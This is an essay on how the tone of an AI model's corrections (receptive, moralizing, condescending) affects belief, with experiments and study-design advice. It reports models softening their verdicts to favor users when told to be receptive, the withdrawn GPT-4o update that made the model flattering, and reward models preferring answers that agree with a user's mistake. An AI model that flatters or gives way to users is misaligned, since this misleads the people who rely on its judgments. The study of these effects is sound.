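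The participants were also onlookers rather than the people being criticized. They gave preferences and predictions, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's belief changed. People may be wrong about what others will listen to. The rewrites may also have been better written in general, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge. Yeomans and colleagues did link receptive language to greater persuasiveness among people who disagreed, but they mainly studied disagreements about opinions, not corrections of fact.

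### Judging first and rewriting afterwards

If developers want receptiveness, they could simply ask a model for it. Isley and colleagues tested whether doing so also changes the model's judgment.

They measured this with a deference score. The model answers each post twice, once when the user tells the story as his own and once when the same story is about somebody else. If the model blames the person less when he is the user, the post scores 1. If it blames him more, the post scores 0, and if it blames him equally, the post scores ½. The deference score is the average over all posts. It can also be written as

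deference = ½ + ½ × (share of posts where the model goes easier on the user − share where it is harder on the user).

A score of 0.5 means that, on balance, the model doesn't favor the user. Suppose a model answers 200 posts and goes easier on the user in 34 (17%), is harder in 10 (5%) and treats the user no differently in 156. The score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, or 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56.

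People disagree about who was in the wrong, and comparing a model with itself avoids having to decide. Even when both the top Reddit comment and a model had blamed the writer, participants in the preference experiment said 27% of the time that the writer was not in the wrong.

The researchers tried two ways of making Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash more receptive. In the first, they described conversational receptiveness to the model and told it to answer that way. In the second, the model answered as usual, then called a tool that rewrote the answer to be more receptive while keeping its original judgment.

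| Deference score | No change | Told to be receptive | Judged first, then rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling Claude to be receptive moved it from slightly harder on users to clearly easier on them. Its deference score, the difference between the two shares, rose from −6 percentage points to +12, which matched Llama 4 Scout, the most deferential of the four models tested without any intervention. When Claude settled its judgment first, its deference score barely moved, but its answers still became 1.4 standard deviations more receptive, and Gemini's became 2.1 standard deviations more receptive.

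A likely reason is that a model asked to do both jobs at once can soften the verdict to sound receptive. If it writes the verdict first, it has a verdict to preserve when it rewrites. The warm models that Rocher and colleagues trained answered without this separate step, which may partly explain why they gave way. But the two studies used different models and questions, so nobody has shown that the two-step method would stop a warm model from giving way.

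A score near 0.5 is a limited measure of honesty. A model scores 0.5 if it is wrong in the same way in both versions of a story, or if it shifts towards some users and away from an equal number of others. The score also covers only one kind of pressure, which side of a quarrel the user is on, and doesn't show what the model would do if the user argued back or started crying. These were moral questions, so a test with factual questions could give different results.

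### Rewriting the condescending answer

The condescending answer to the parent was: "No, and a little reading would have told you so. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link. Statistics can be hard to follow, so leave this one to the experts." The two-step method is one possible way to repair it.

1. Fix the judgment. The sentence that has to survive is "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism." Nothing that follows may weaken it.
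2. Cut the contempt. "A little reading would have told you so" is rude and also unreliable, since a parent who read the CDC's revised page would have learned that studies "have not ruled out" a link. "Leave this one to the experts" goes too. What remains is the plain answer.
3. Explain the evidence instead of warning her that it's difficult. "Found no link" can become "found that those who had the vaccine before age two were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism later". This is more specific and needs no statistics.
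4. Acknowledge where the idea came from. "You may have heard about a 1998 report on 12 children that suggested a link. The journal later retracted it." The word "may" is a hedge, but it applies to what the parent has heard, about which the assistant really is unsure. It doesn't apply to the vaccine.
5. Add a point of agreement and an invitation, if they fit. It's true that checking is reasonable, and she may have a worry that she didn't mention.

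The result is:

> No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found that those who had the vaccine before age two were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism later. You may have heard about a 1998 report on 12 children that suggested a link, but the journal later retracted it. It's reasonable to check that a vaccine is safe, and if something else you've read worries you, I can go through it with you.

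The "no" comes first so that she can't mistake the acknowledgment for agreement. The answer leaves out "you know what's best for your child" because saying that would endorse the rumor if she still believes it. It also leaves out "we both want your daughter to be healthy", which might sound warm from a nurse but false from a program.

A quick check is to delete every sentence about the reader and see whether the claim is still as firm as in the plain answer. The claim here is still as firm, but deleting those sentences from the answer about "different views" leaves nothing about the vaccine.

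The last two steps are optional. Rand's affirming debunker did no better than a neutral one, so a parent who asks a short question may be happy with the plain answer. Those steps are more useful when she has said she believes the rumor or is afraid.

Suppose she replies that her nephew stopped talking a month after his vaccination. This is a reason for the assistant to be gentler, but not to change its judgment. It can accept that she saw what she describes, then explain that the first signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine, so some children will show them soon after vaccination whether or not the vaccine has any effect. It can say "I'm sorry, that must have been frightening to watch" before this explanation, but it shouldn't say "You could be right about his case", because it would be abandoning the correction to console her.

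### When a moral remark is warranted

A moral judgment isn't preachy when the question calls for one. The Reddit users had asked whether they were in the wrong, so "yes, you were" isn't a lecture. An assistant that only listed perspectives would be giving way.

Some moral questions also have answers that no reasonable person disputes. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to present several views on whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It admitted that its general neutrality might be controversial, because the assistant could stay neutral on things that some people consider immoral. OpenAI also didn't want its models to refuse to discuss sensitive subjects, because it regarded refusing as a way of pursuing an agenda.

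Correcting someone is harder when it involves a moral consideration they haven't raised. Suppose the parent writes, "My daughter hasn't had the MMR vaccine. Help me write a note telling her daycare that she has." She hasn't asked for an opinion, but other families will rely on the note. An assistant could reply, "I can't help with a note that says she's had it, because the daycare may use that information to protect babies who are too young for the vaccine. I can help you ask what it requires, or find an appointment." This reply includes a moral reason, without which the refusal would be harder to understand, but it doesn't call her selfish or discuss her civic duties.

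If a parent asks only how long measles lasts, a paragraph about people who refuse vaccines would be preachy, because her question doesn't depend on it. If she also mentions that her daughter has measles and that they are visiting a newborn tomorrow, the assistant should tell her to stay away from the baby and call a doctor. She didn't ask for that advice, but she would almost certainly want it, and the baby could become seriously ill without it.

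These cases differ in whether the remark gives the person something she needs for a decision or merely expresses disapproval. The email example in the revised Spec follows the same reasoning. Telling the user that he might regret sending an angry message gives him something to consider before he acts, while telling him that anger is unworthy of him does not.

One could object that an assistant that moralizes so rarely will make wrongdoing seem normal, especially when millions of people use it. If a friend heard about the note to the daycare and mentioned only the practical risks, we might think less of the friend. But the friend knows the parent and has to face her opinion of them if they judge her unfairly. An assistant usually knows only a few sentences about her situation, and because it talks to so many people, its mistaken reproaches would also reach millions. This is a reason to be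 slow to judge the person while still stating clearly the consequences for others.

### Whether gentle wording serves the user

Some people will suspect that an assistant speaks gently to keep them coming back. They have reason to, because companies benefit when people return, and Rocher and colleagues note that the pressure to build engaging AI remains even after some companies withdrew overly agreeable models. The evidence for receptiveness doesn't remove this worry, because participants who said they would rather take their own problems to the receptive commenter were reporting the kind of preference that a company could profit from.

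People also like being told they are right. Isley and colleagues cite earlier work in the same setting in which people preferred answers that assigned them less blame. User ratings therefore reward both receptive corrections and flattering falsehoods, so a company that trained on ratings alone would have no reason to avoid flattery. This is a reason to check separately whether the judgment is accurate, but there is nothing wrong with delivering an accurate judgment kindly.

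The charge of manipulation is more serious. Receptive wording works whether or not a claim is true, so an assistant could use it just as easily to persuade the parent that the vaccine *does* cause autism. If the wording changes her mind without giving her a better reason, it seems to bypass her judgment.

Every answer has a tone, and a condescending one can give a worried parent a motive to dismiss it that has nothing to do with the evidence. Removing the condescension leaves her to weigh the health records. Adding something to the answer needs more justification. One test is whether the wording would still work if the assistant explained why it had chosen it. Explaining "I mentioned the 1998 report because many people's worry comes from it" would do no harm. Explaining "I said I'd been worrying about your daughter so that you would trust me" would spoil the effect, because the assistant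 had only pretended to worry.

The acknowledgment in the rewritten answer passes that test because it is true and gives the parent relevant information that she can check. Invented feelings, praise that every user receives, and the omission of contrary facts would fail. OpenAI's 2025 Spec likewise prohibited models from steering users towards an agenda through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

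A parent who finds even honest acknowledgments cloying can ask the assistant to leave them out. It should then give her only the first three sentences of the rewritten answer.

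## How to measure the effect of tone

None of the experiments described so far showed people the same correct answer from an assistant in plain, moralizing, controlling, condescending and hedged tones and then measured what they believed. Rand's unpublished experiments come closest, but they compared only affirming, neutral and condescending tones, and only on conspiracy theories. A fuller experiment would be fairly simple but would need many participants.

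### One answer in five versions

Researchers could start with about 40 accurate claims that answer questions drawn at random from a large collection of real ones. For each question, they would write five answers with the same facts and word count, differing only in one sentence that sets the tone. For the parent's question, the shared part could be "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link."

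| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | That is the answer to the question about the MMR vaccine and autism that you asked. |
| Moralizing | Vaccinating is the right thing to do, and parents who refuse are failing in their duty. |
| Controlling | You must stop listening to this rumor, and you must book the appointment today without excuses. |
| Condescending | A little reading would have told you so, but statistics can be hard for some people. |
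| Hedged | That is the answer to the question that you asked. (The shared part becomes "It seems that the MMR vaccine may not cause autism" and "appear to have found no link".) |

Every answer has 37 words. Without its dull last sentence, the plain answer would be shorter than the others, and people might react to the length. The moralizing sentence doesn't mention babies too young for the vaccine, because that would add a fact and another reason to vaccinate. The hedged answer makes a weaker claim than the others, so comparing it with the plain one shows the effect of understating the evidence, not of preaching.

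A sixth group would read 37 words about something unrelated. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell a weaker correction from a backfire.

Writing 200 answers by hand is slow, so researchers may want to use a language model, but models tend to change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, and it nearly always corrected the typos too. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of good spelling. They propose rewriting twice instead. The model turns a plain answer into a condescending one, then turns that one back into a plain answer, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. The typos are gone from both, so spelling no longer affects the comparison.

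This works only if the model makes the same unintended changes in both directions and if their effects simply add to the effect of tone. Reber and colleagues tested it on reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, not on human readers. For short answers, it is safer to keep the factual sentences fixed and let the model write only the last one.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple comparisons of texts can be badly biased, because texts that differ in the feature being studied also differ in other ways. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), researchers built two chatbots to differ in sycophancy and tried to adjust their tone, but the chatbots still differed in how positive and negative they sounded when a user had a misconception.

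### Checking the facts and the tone

Before the main experiment, researchers should check that the facts match in every version of the answer. They can ask a separate group of readers what each version says about the vaccine, how many children the study covered, and how certain the answer sounds. Responses should be similar for the plain, moralizing, controlling and condescending versions. If the condescending version sounds more certain than the others, researchers should rewrite it.

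To test the tone, the same readers can rate each answer for judgment of people, commands, condescension and expressed doubt. The condescending version should score high on condescension and about the same as the plain version on the other three. This may be hard to achieve because a moral reproach can easily sound condescending too. If the ratings overlap, researchers would have to report that and be careful about attributing any effect to one tone.

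Each answer needs many raters. In *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), the two main annotators agreed only moderately on which passages were condescending, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Publishing every message also helps, because others can then judge the wording. Cox and colleagues published all 316 messages their participants saw.

### What to ask, and when

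Each participant would first rate a dozen claims from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then read one answer about one of them and rate that claim again. Researchers have worried about asking the same question twice close together. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that they usually place the two ratings as far apart as possible, and that an influential study supporting this repeated measure design used only six experiments with convenience samples. Mixing the claim with eleven others and putting an unrelated task between the two ratings should help.

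Researchers have to collect the second belief rating before asking any question about tone or trust, because asking people whether they felt insulted might change what they say they believe. They can then ask separately about the assistant's expertise, honesty and goodwill. It is better to observe some outcomes than to ask about them, such as whether participants choose to put their next question to the same assistant or a different one, and whether those who read about a vaccine choose to open a page for booking it. Four weeks later, everyone would rate the claim again.

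Studies of tone need to measure belief directly, because people's ratings of how convincing an assistant was can miss its effect on them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked with a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and with a neutral one. They rated the two about equally likeable and convincing, even though the paper reports that their values changed.

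### People who already agree and people who leave

An experiment on tone should include people who already accept or half believe the claim, as well as people who reject it. A parent who rates "the MMR vaccine does not cause autism" at 95 out of 100 can hardly become more convinced, but a contemptuous answer might make her less so. Plenty of users ask about things they already half believe, and an assistant could weaken that belief without anyone noticing.

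Selecting people for their low ratings also creates a false gain. Some of them will have given a low rating by mistake or in a passing mood, and will give a higher one next time whatever they read. Researchers can measure this drift in the no-answer group if they recruit that group in the same way.

Including people who already agree with the information dilutes the average effect of tone, since even a plain answer would change their beliefs little. Studies should therefore report results separately by starting belief. If sceptics make up a third of the sample, the whole sample must be three times as large as a sample of sceptics alone to measure the effect on them with the same precision.

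Few people will abandon a 37-word answer, so researchers also need to run the experiment with a full conversation that participants can leave at any time without losing their payment. Suppose 100 people talk to a plain assistant, all of them finish, and their belief in the accurate claim rises by 12 points on average. Another 100 talk to a condescending assistant. Twenty-five leave before it gives any evidence and don't change their minds, and the other 75 finish and also gain 12 points on average. Comparing only the people who finished shows no difference between the tones. When everyone is counted, the average gain is 12 points with the plain assistant and 9 with the condescending one, which is a quarter less.

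The real distortion could be worse, because the people who leave are probably the most irritated. Researchers should ask everyone, including those who left, for a final rating, and analyze people in the group they were first assigned to. If some never reply, the analysis should show how the result changes under different assumptions about what they believe.

### How many people

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

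n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the top of the fraction is 2 × 7.84 × 625 = 9,800. Detecting a 7-point difference then requires 9,800 ÷ 49 = 200 people per group, and detecting a 2-point difference requires 9,800 ÷ 4 = 2,450.

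The smaller difference is the more realistic target. Wu and colleagues' plain answers moved people by 15.6 points, so a tone that reduced this by 7 points would remove nearly half of the benefit. The link between trust and belief change suggested a loss of about 2 points for a condescending assistant, which the conspiracy experiments were too small to detect. An experiment with six groups would need 14,700 people to detect it.

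Comparing four tones with the plain version creates four chances of a false alarm. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold of 1.25% for each comparison raises the required sample to about 3,490 people per group. Adjusting for what each person believed beforehand lowers it. If the first and second belief ratings correlate at 0.7, this adjustment removes about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49) and reduces the sample to about 1,780 per group, or 10,700 in all. Recruiting that many people is expensive, but Kerr and colleagues' experiment on uncertainty had about as many participants.

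### Showing that tone doesn't matter

If the experiment finds no significant difference between the moralizing and plain answers, moralizing could still be harmful, because a small experiment can miss even a large effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", most of which relied on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the tones differ enough to matter, then checks whether the data reject it. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points either way. They then test whether they can reject both a loss of 2 points or more and a gain of 2 points or more. If they can, the tones are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. An ordinary significance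 test checks whether the 95% interval excludes zero, so the two tests together have four possible results.

| People per group | Difference from plain | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,680 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | −1.8 to +0.8 | Any loss is too small to matter |
| 2,680 | −2.5 | −3.6 to −1.4 | −3.8 to −1.2 | A real loss, perhaps large enough to matter |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | −1.7 to −0.3 | A real loss, but too small to matter |
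| 200 | −1.0 | −5.1 to +3.1 | −5.9 to +3.9 | Undecided |

These invented results all use a standard deviation of 25. Lakens's formula gives a sample size of about 2,680 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points if the true difference is zero. That is slightly more than the 2,450 per group needed to detect a 2-point difference.

Many of the reassuring results about tone belong in the last row, because the studies detected no harm but did not rule it out.

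The 2-point limit is a judgment. Someone who runs an assistant with a billion users might care about a difference of 1 point, which would take four times as many participants to test. Most importantly, researchers should choose the limit before they see the results.

### One topic is not enough

An experiment with 100,000 people and a single question about the MMR vaccine would measure the effect of condescension very precisely for that question, but the effect could be quite different for a question about taxes or the moon landings. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, worked out how misleading a single topic can be, using realistic figures from research on how party endorsements sway opinion. With 1,000 participants and one randomly chosen topic, the 95% confidence interval contained the typical effect across topics only 72% of the time.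 With 3,000 participants this fell to 51%, because the interval narrows around the effect for that one topic.

Suppose the effect of a condescending tone varies between claims with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 2,450 people per group, the standard error from sampling people is about 0.7 points. If everyone reads about the same claim, the standard error for the typical claim is √(0.7² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 points, three times as large. If the same number of people are spread over 40 claims, it is √(0.7² + 2²/40) ≈ 0.8 points. The extra claims take some time to write but require no extra participants.

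Clifford and Rainey recommend drawing topics at random, running the same experiment on each, and combining the results in a hierarchical model, which estimates the typical effect and how much it varies across topics. With 40 claims, each group has only about 60 people per claim, so the estimates for individual claims are noisy, and the model pulls the most extreme ones towards the average.

Experiments should vary the wording as well as the topic. "A little reading would have told you so" is only one way to be condescending, and it may be unusually irritating. Several people should each write their own version of every tone for every claim, so that the results don't depend on one writer's idea of condescension. Single-topic studies are still useful early on, when researchers want to know whether an effect exists at all and can pick a subject where they expect it to be large.

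### Measuring reactance

Measuring reactance can help explain a result, but it can't replace the belief rating. Most researchers start from Dillard and Shen's items. Hachaturyan and colleagues, for example, asked people whether the message "tried to manipulate me" or "tried to pressure me", and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly "unfavorable", "negative" or "bad".

The questions about thoughts are the weakest part for this purpose. A parent who thinks "how rude" and one who thinks "that's false" would both report negative thoughts, but only the second has rejected the claim. Asking people to write down their thoughts preserves the difference, but the answers can be hard to classify. Reynolds-Tylus gives the example of "Is this claim true?", which might express either doubt or curiosity.

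Tone also affects some parts of the scale more than others. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on messages from a smart thermostat, the wording accounted for about 13% of the variation in perceived threat, 8% in anger and under 5% in negative thoughts. A researcher who reports only perceived threat will therefore tend to find a larger effect of tone than one who reports only negative thoughts. Researchers also often reword the threat items, as van Meurs and colleagues note, which makes studies harder to compare.

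Other scales also have problems. A four-item scale from 2005 is quick, but according to Reynolds-Tylus it doesn't reliably separate reactance from the threat that is supposed to cause it. The ten-item Salzburger State Reactance Scale, which *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* adapts, includes the item "I had a negative opinion about the source". That item is close to a measure of source credibility, so researchers using the scale couldn't easily tell resistance to an order from distrust of the speaker. LMU Munich's *Measuring psychological reactance in a changing world* presents a new scale with 35 items in seven dimensions, but describes it as preliminary and asks researchers to get in touch before using it.

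The four threat items and the four anger items would be enough for this experiment, with each set reported separately. Researchers could use the scores to suggest why a tone failed, but not to prove it, because nobody can randomly assign people to be angry.

### Automated raters of preachiness

A developer can't read millions of answers to find out how often an assistant preaches, but a language model can rate them. Tools for this already exist, such as Anthropic's Bloom, which generates tests for whatever behavior a researcher names. However, the model's ratings may not match readers' judgments of what counts as preachy.

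In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had people and language models label 150 German passages as moralizing or not, defining moralizing as the use of moral values to support a demand. The models labeled 59% of the passages moralizing, the project's experts 38%, and student assistants 23–24%. Many of the models' false positives were neutral or quoted passages containing words such as "duty" or "responsibility". A model like that might flag a plain answer about whether parents have a legal duty to vaccinate. The models also missed moralizing when the demand was only implied. Their definition differs slightly from the one used here, but detecting a verdict on the reader requires the same kind of interpretation.

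Models are better raters when there is less to interpret. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a model agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether other models had helped with a request, deflected it or refused (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93). The kappas fell to 0.59 and 0.51 on whether an answer had engaged with the user's reasons, because the model found engagement where the reviewers didn't. When it found none, the reviewers agreed 96% of the time. A model that over-detects preaching could be useful in the same way if researchers accepted its negative ratings and had a person check the positive ones.

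Such a rater should be judged against ordinary users, since the question is how they react. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model is good enough. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining humans at least as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the humans. The test needs several people to label each answer and each person to label many answers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea for cases where different answers have different raters.

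Even a rater that passes can lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The most capable models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real effect. Newer models probably do better, but a model's accuracy explained little of the risk, and the choice of prompt explained almost none. Using 100 human labels alone kept false alarms to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. The available corrections reduced false alarms but made the tests miss many more real effects.

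A developer should settle on the model and prompt before looking at any results, and have people label a random sample of answers. The sample should include polite corrections, because a rater might mistake firmness for preaching, much as tests for sycophancy can mistake politeness for giving in to the user.

### Tests in real products

A developer would also want to repeat the experiment in its product, where users aren't paid to keep reading. It could randomly assign users to an assistant with its usual instructions or to one told to leave out moral remarks and commands. Randomizing by user rather than by answer keeps the tone consistent for each person and lets the effects of repeated lecturing build up.

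The realistic comparison is between the current assistant and a less preachy version, since it would be wrong to deliberately insult users without their consent or to withhold a correct answer about a drug dose to create a control group. A few days after users ask about a claim, the developer could ask those who had agreed to take part what they believe about it. Many won't reply, and those who disliked the answer may be the least likely to, so the developer also has to compare reply rates between the groups.

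Companies already run tests of this kind, but they measure other outcomes. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it tests new models on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, none of which measures whether users believe a correct answer.

Users can give a thumbs-up to a false answer that agrees with them as easily as to a tactful correction, and systems trained on people's preferences can inherit this bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), researchers took questions that contained a user's mistake and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score.

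Users also rate some responses much more often than others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on heart reactions, which are rare and were chosen partly because they correlate with users returning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a deployed chat product, found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant is thanking them and wishing them a good night, and often skip it after a clarifying question. Someone who leaves in disgust after the second message may therefore never rate anything. Models trained to predict the ratings also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

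In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, good ratings from users persuaded the company to release it.

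A thumbs-down is still a reason to read the conversation, and the assistant may well have lectured the parent who gave it. But she may also have learned that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, and the only way to find out is to ask her.
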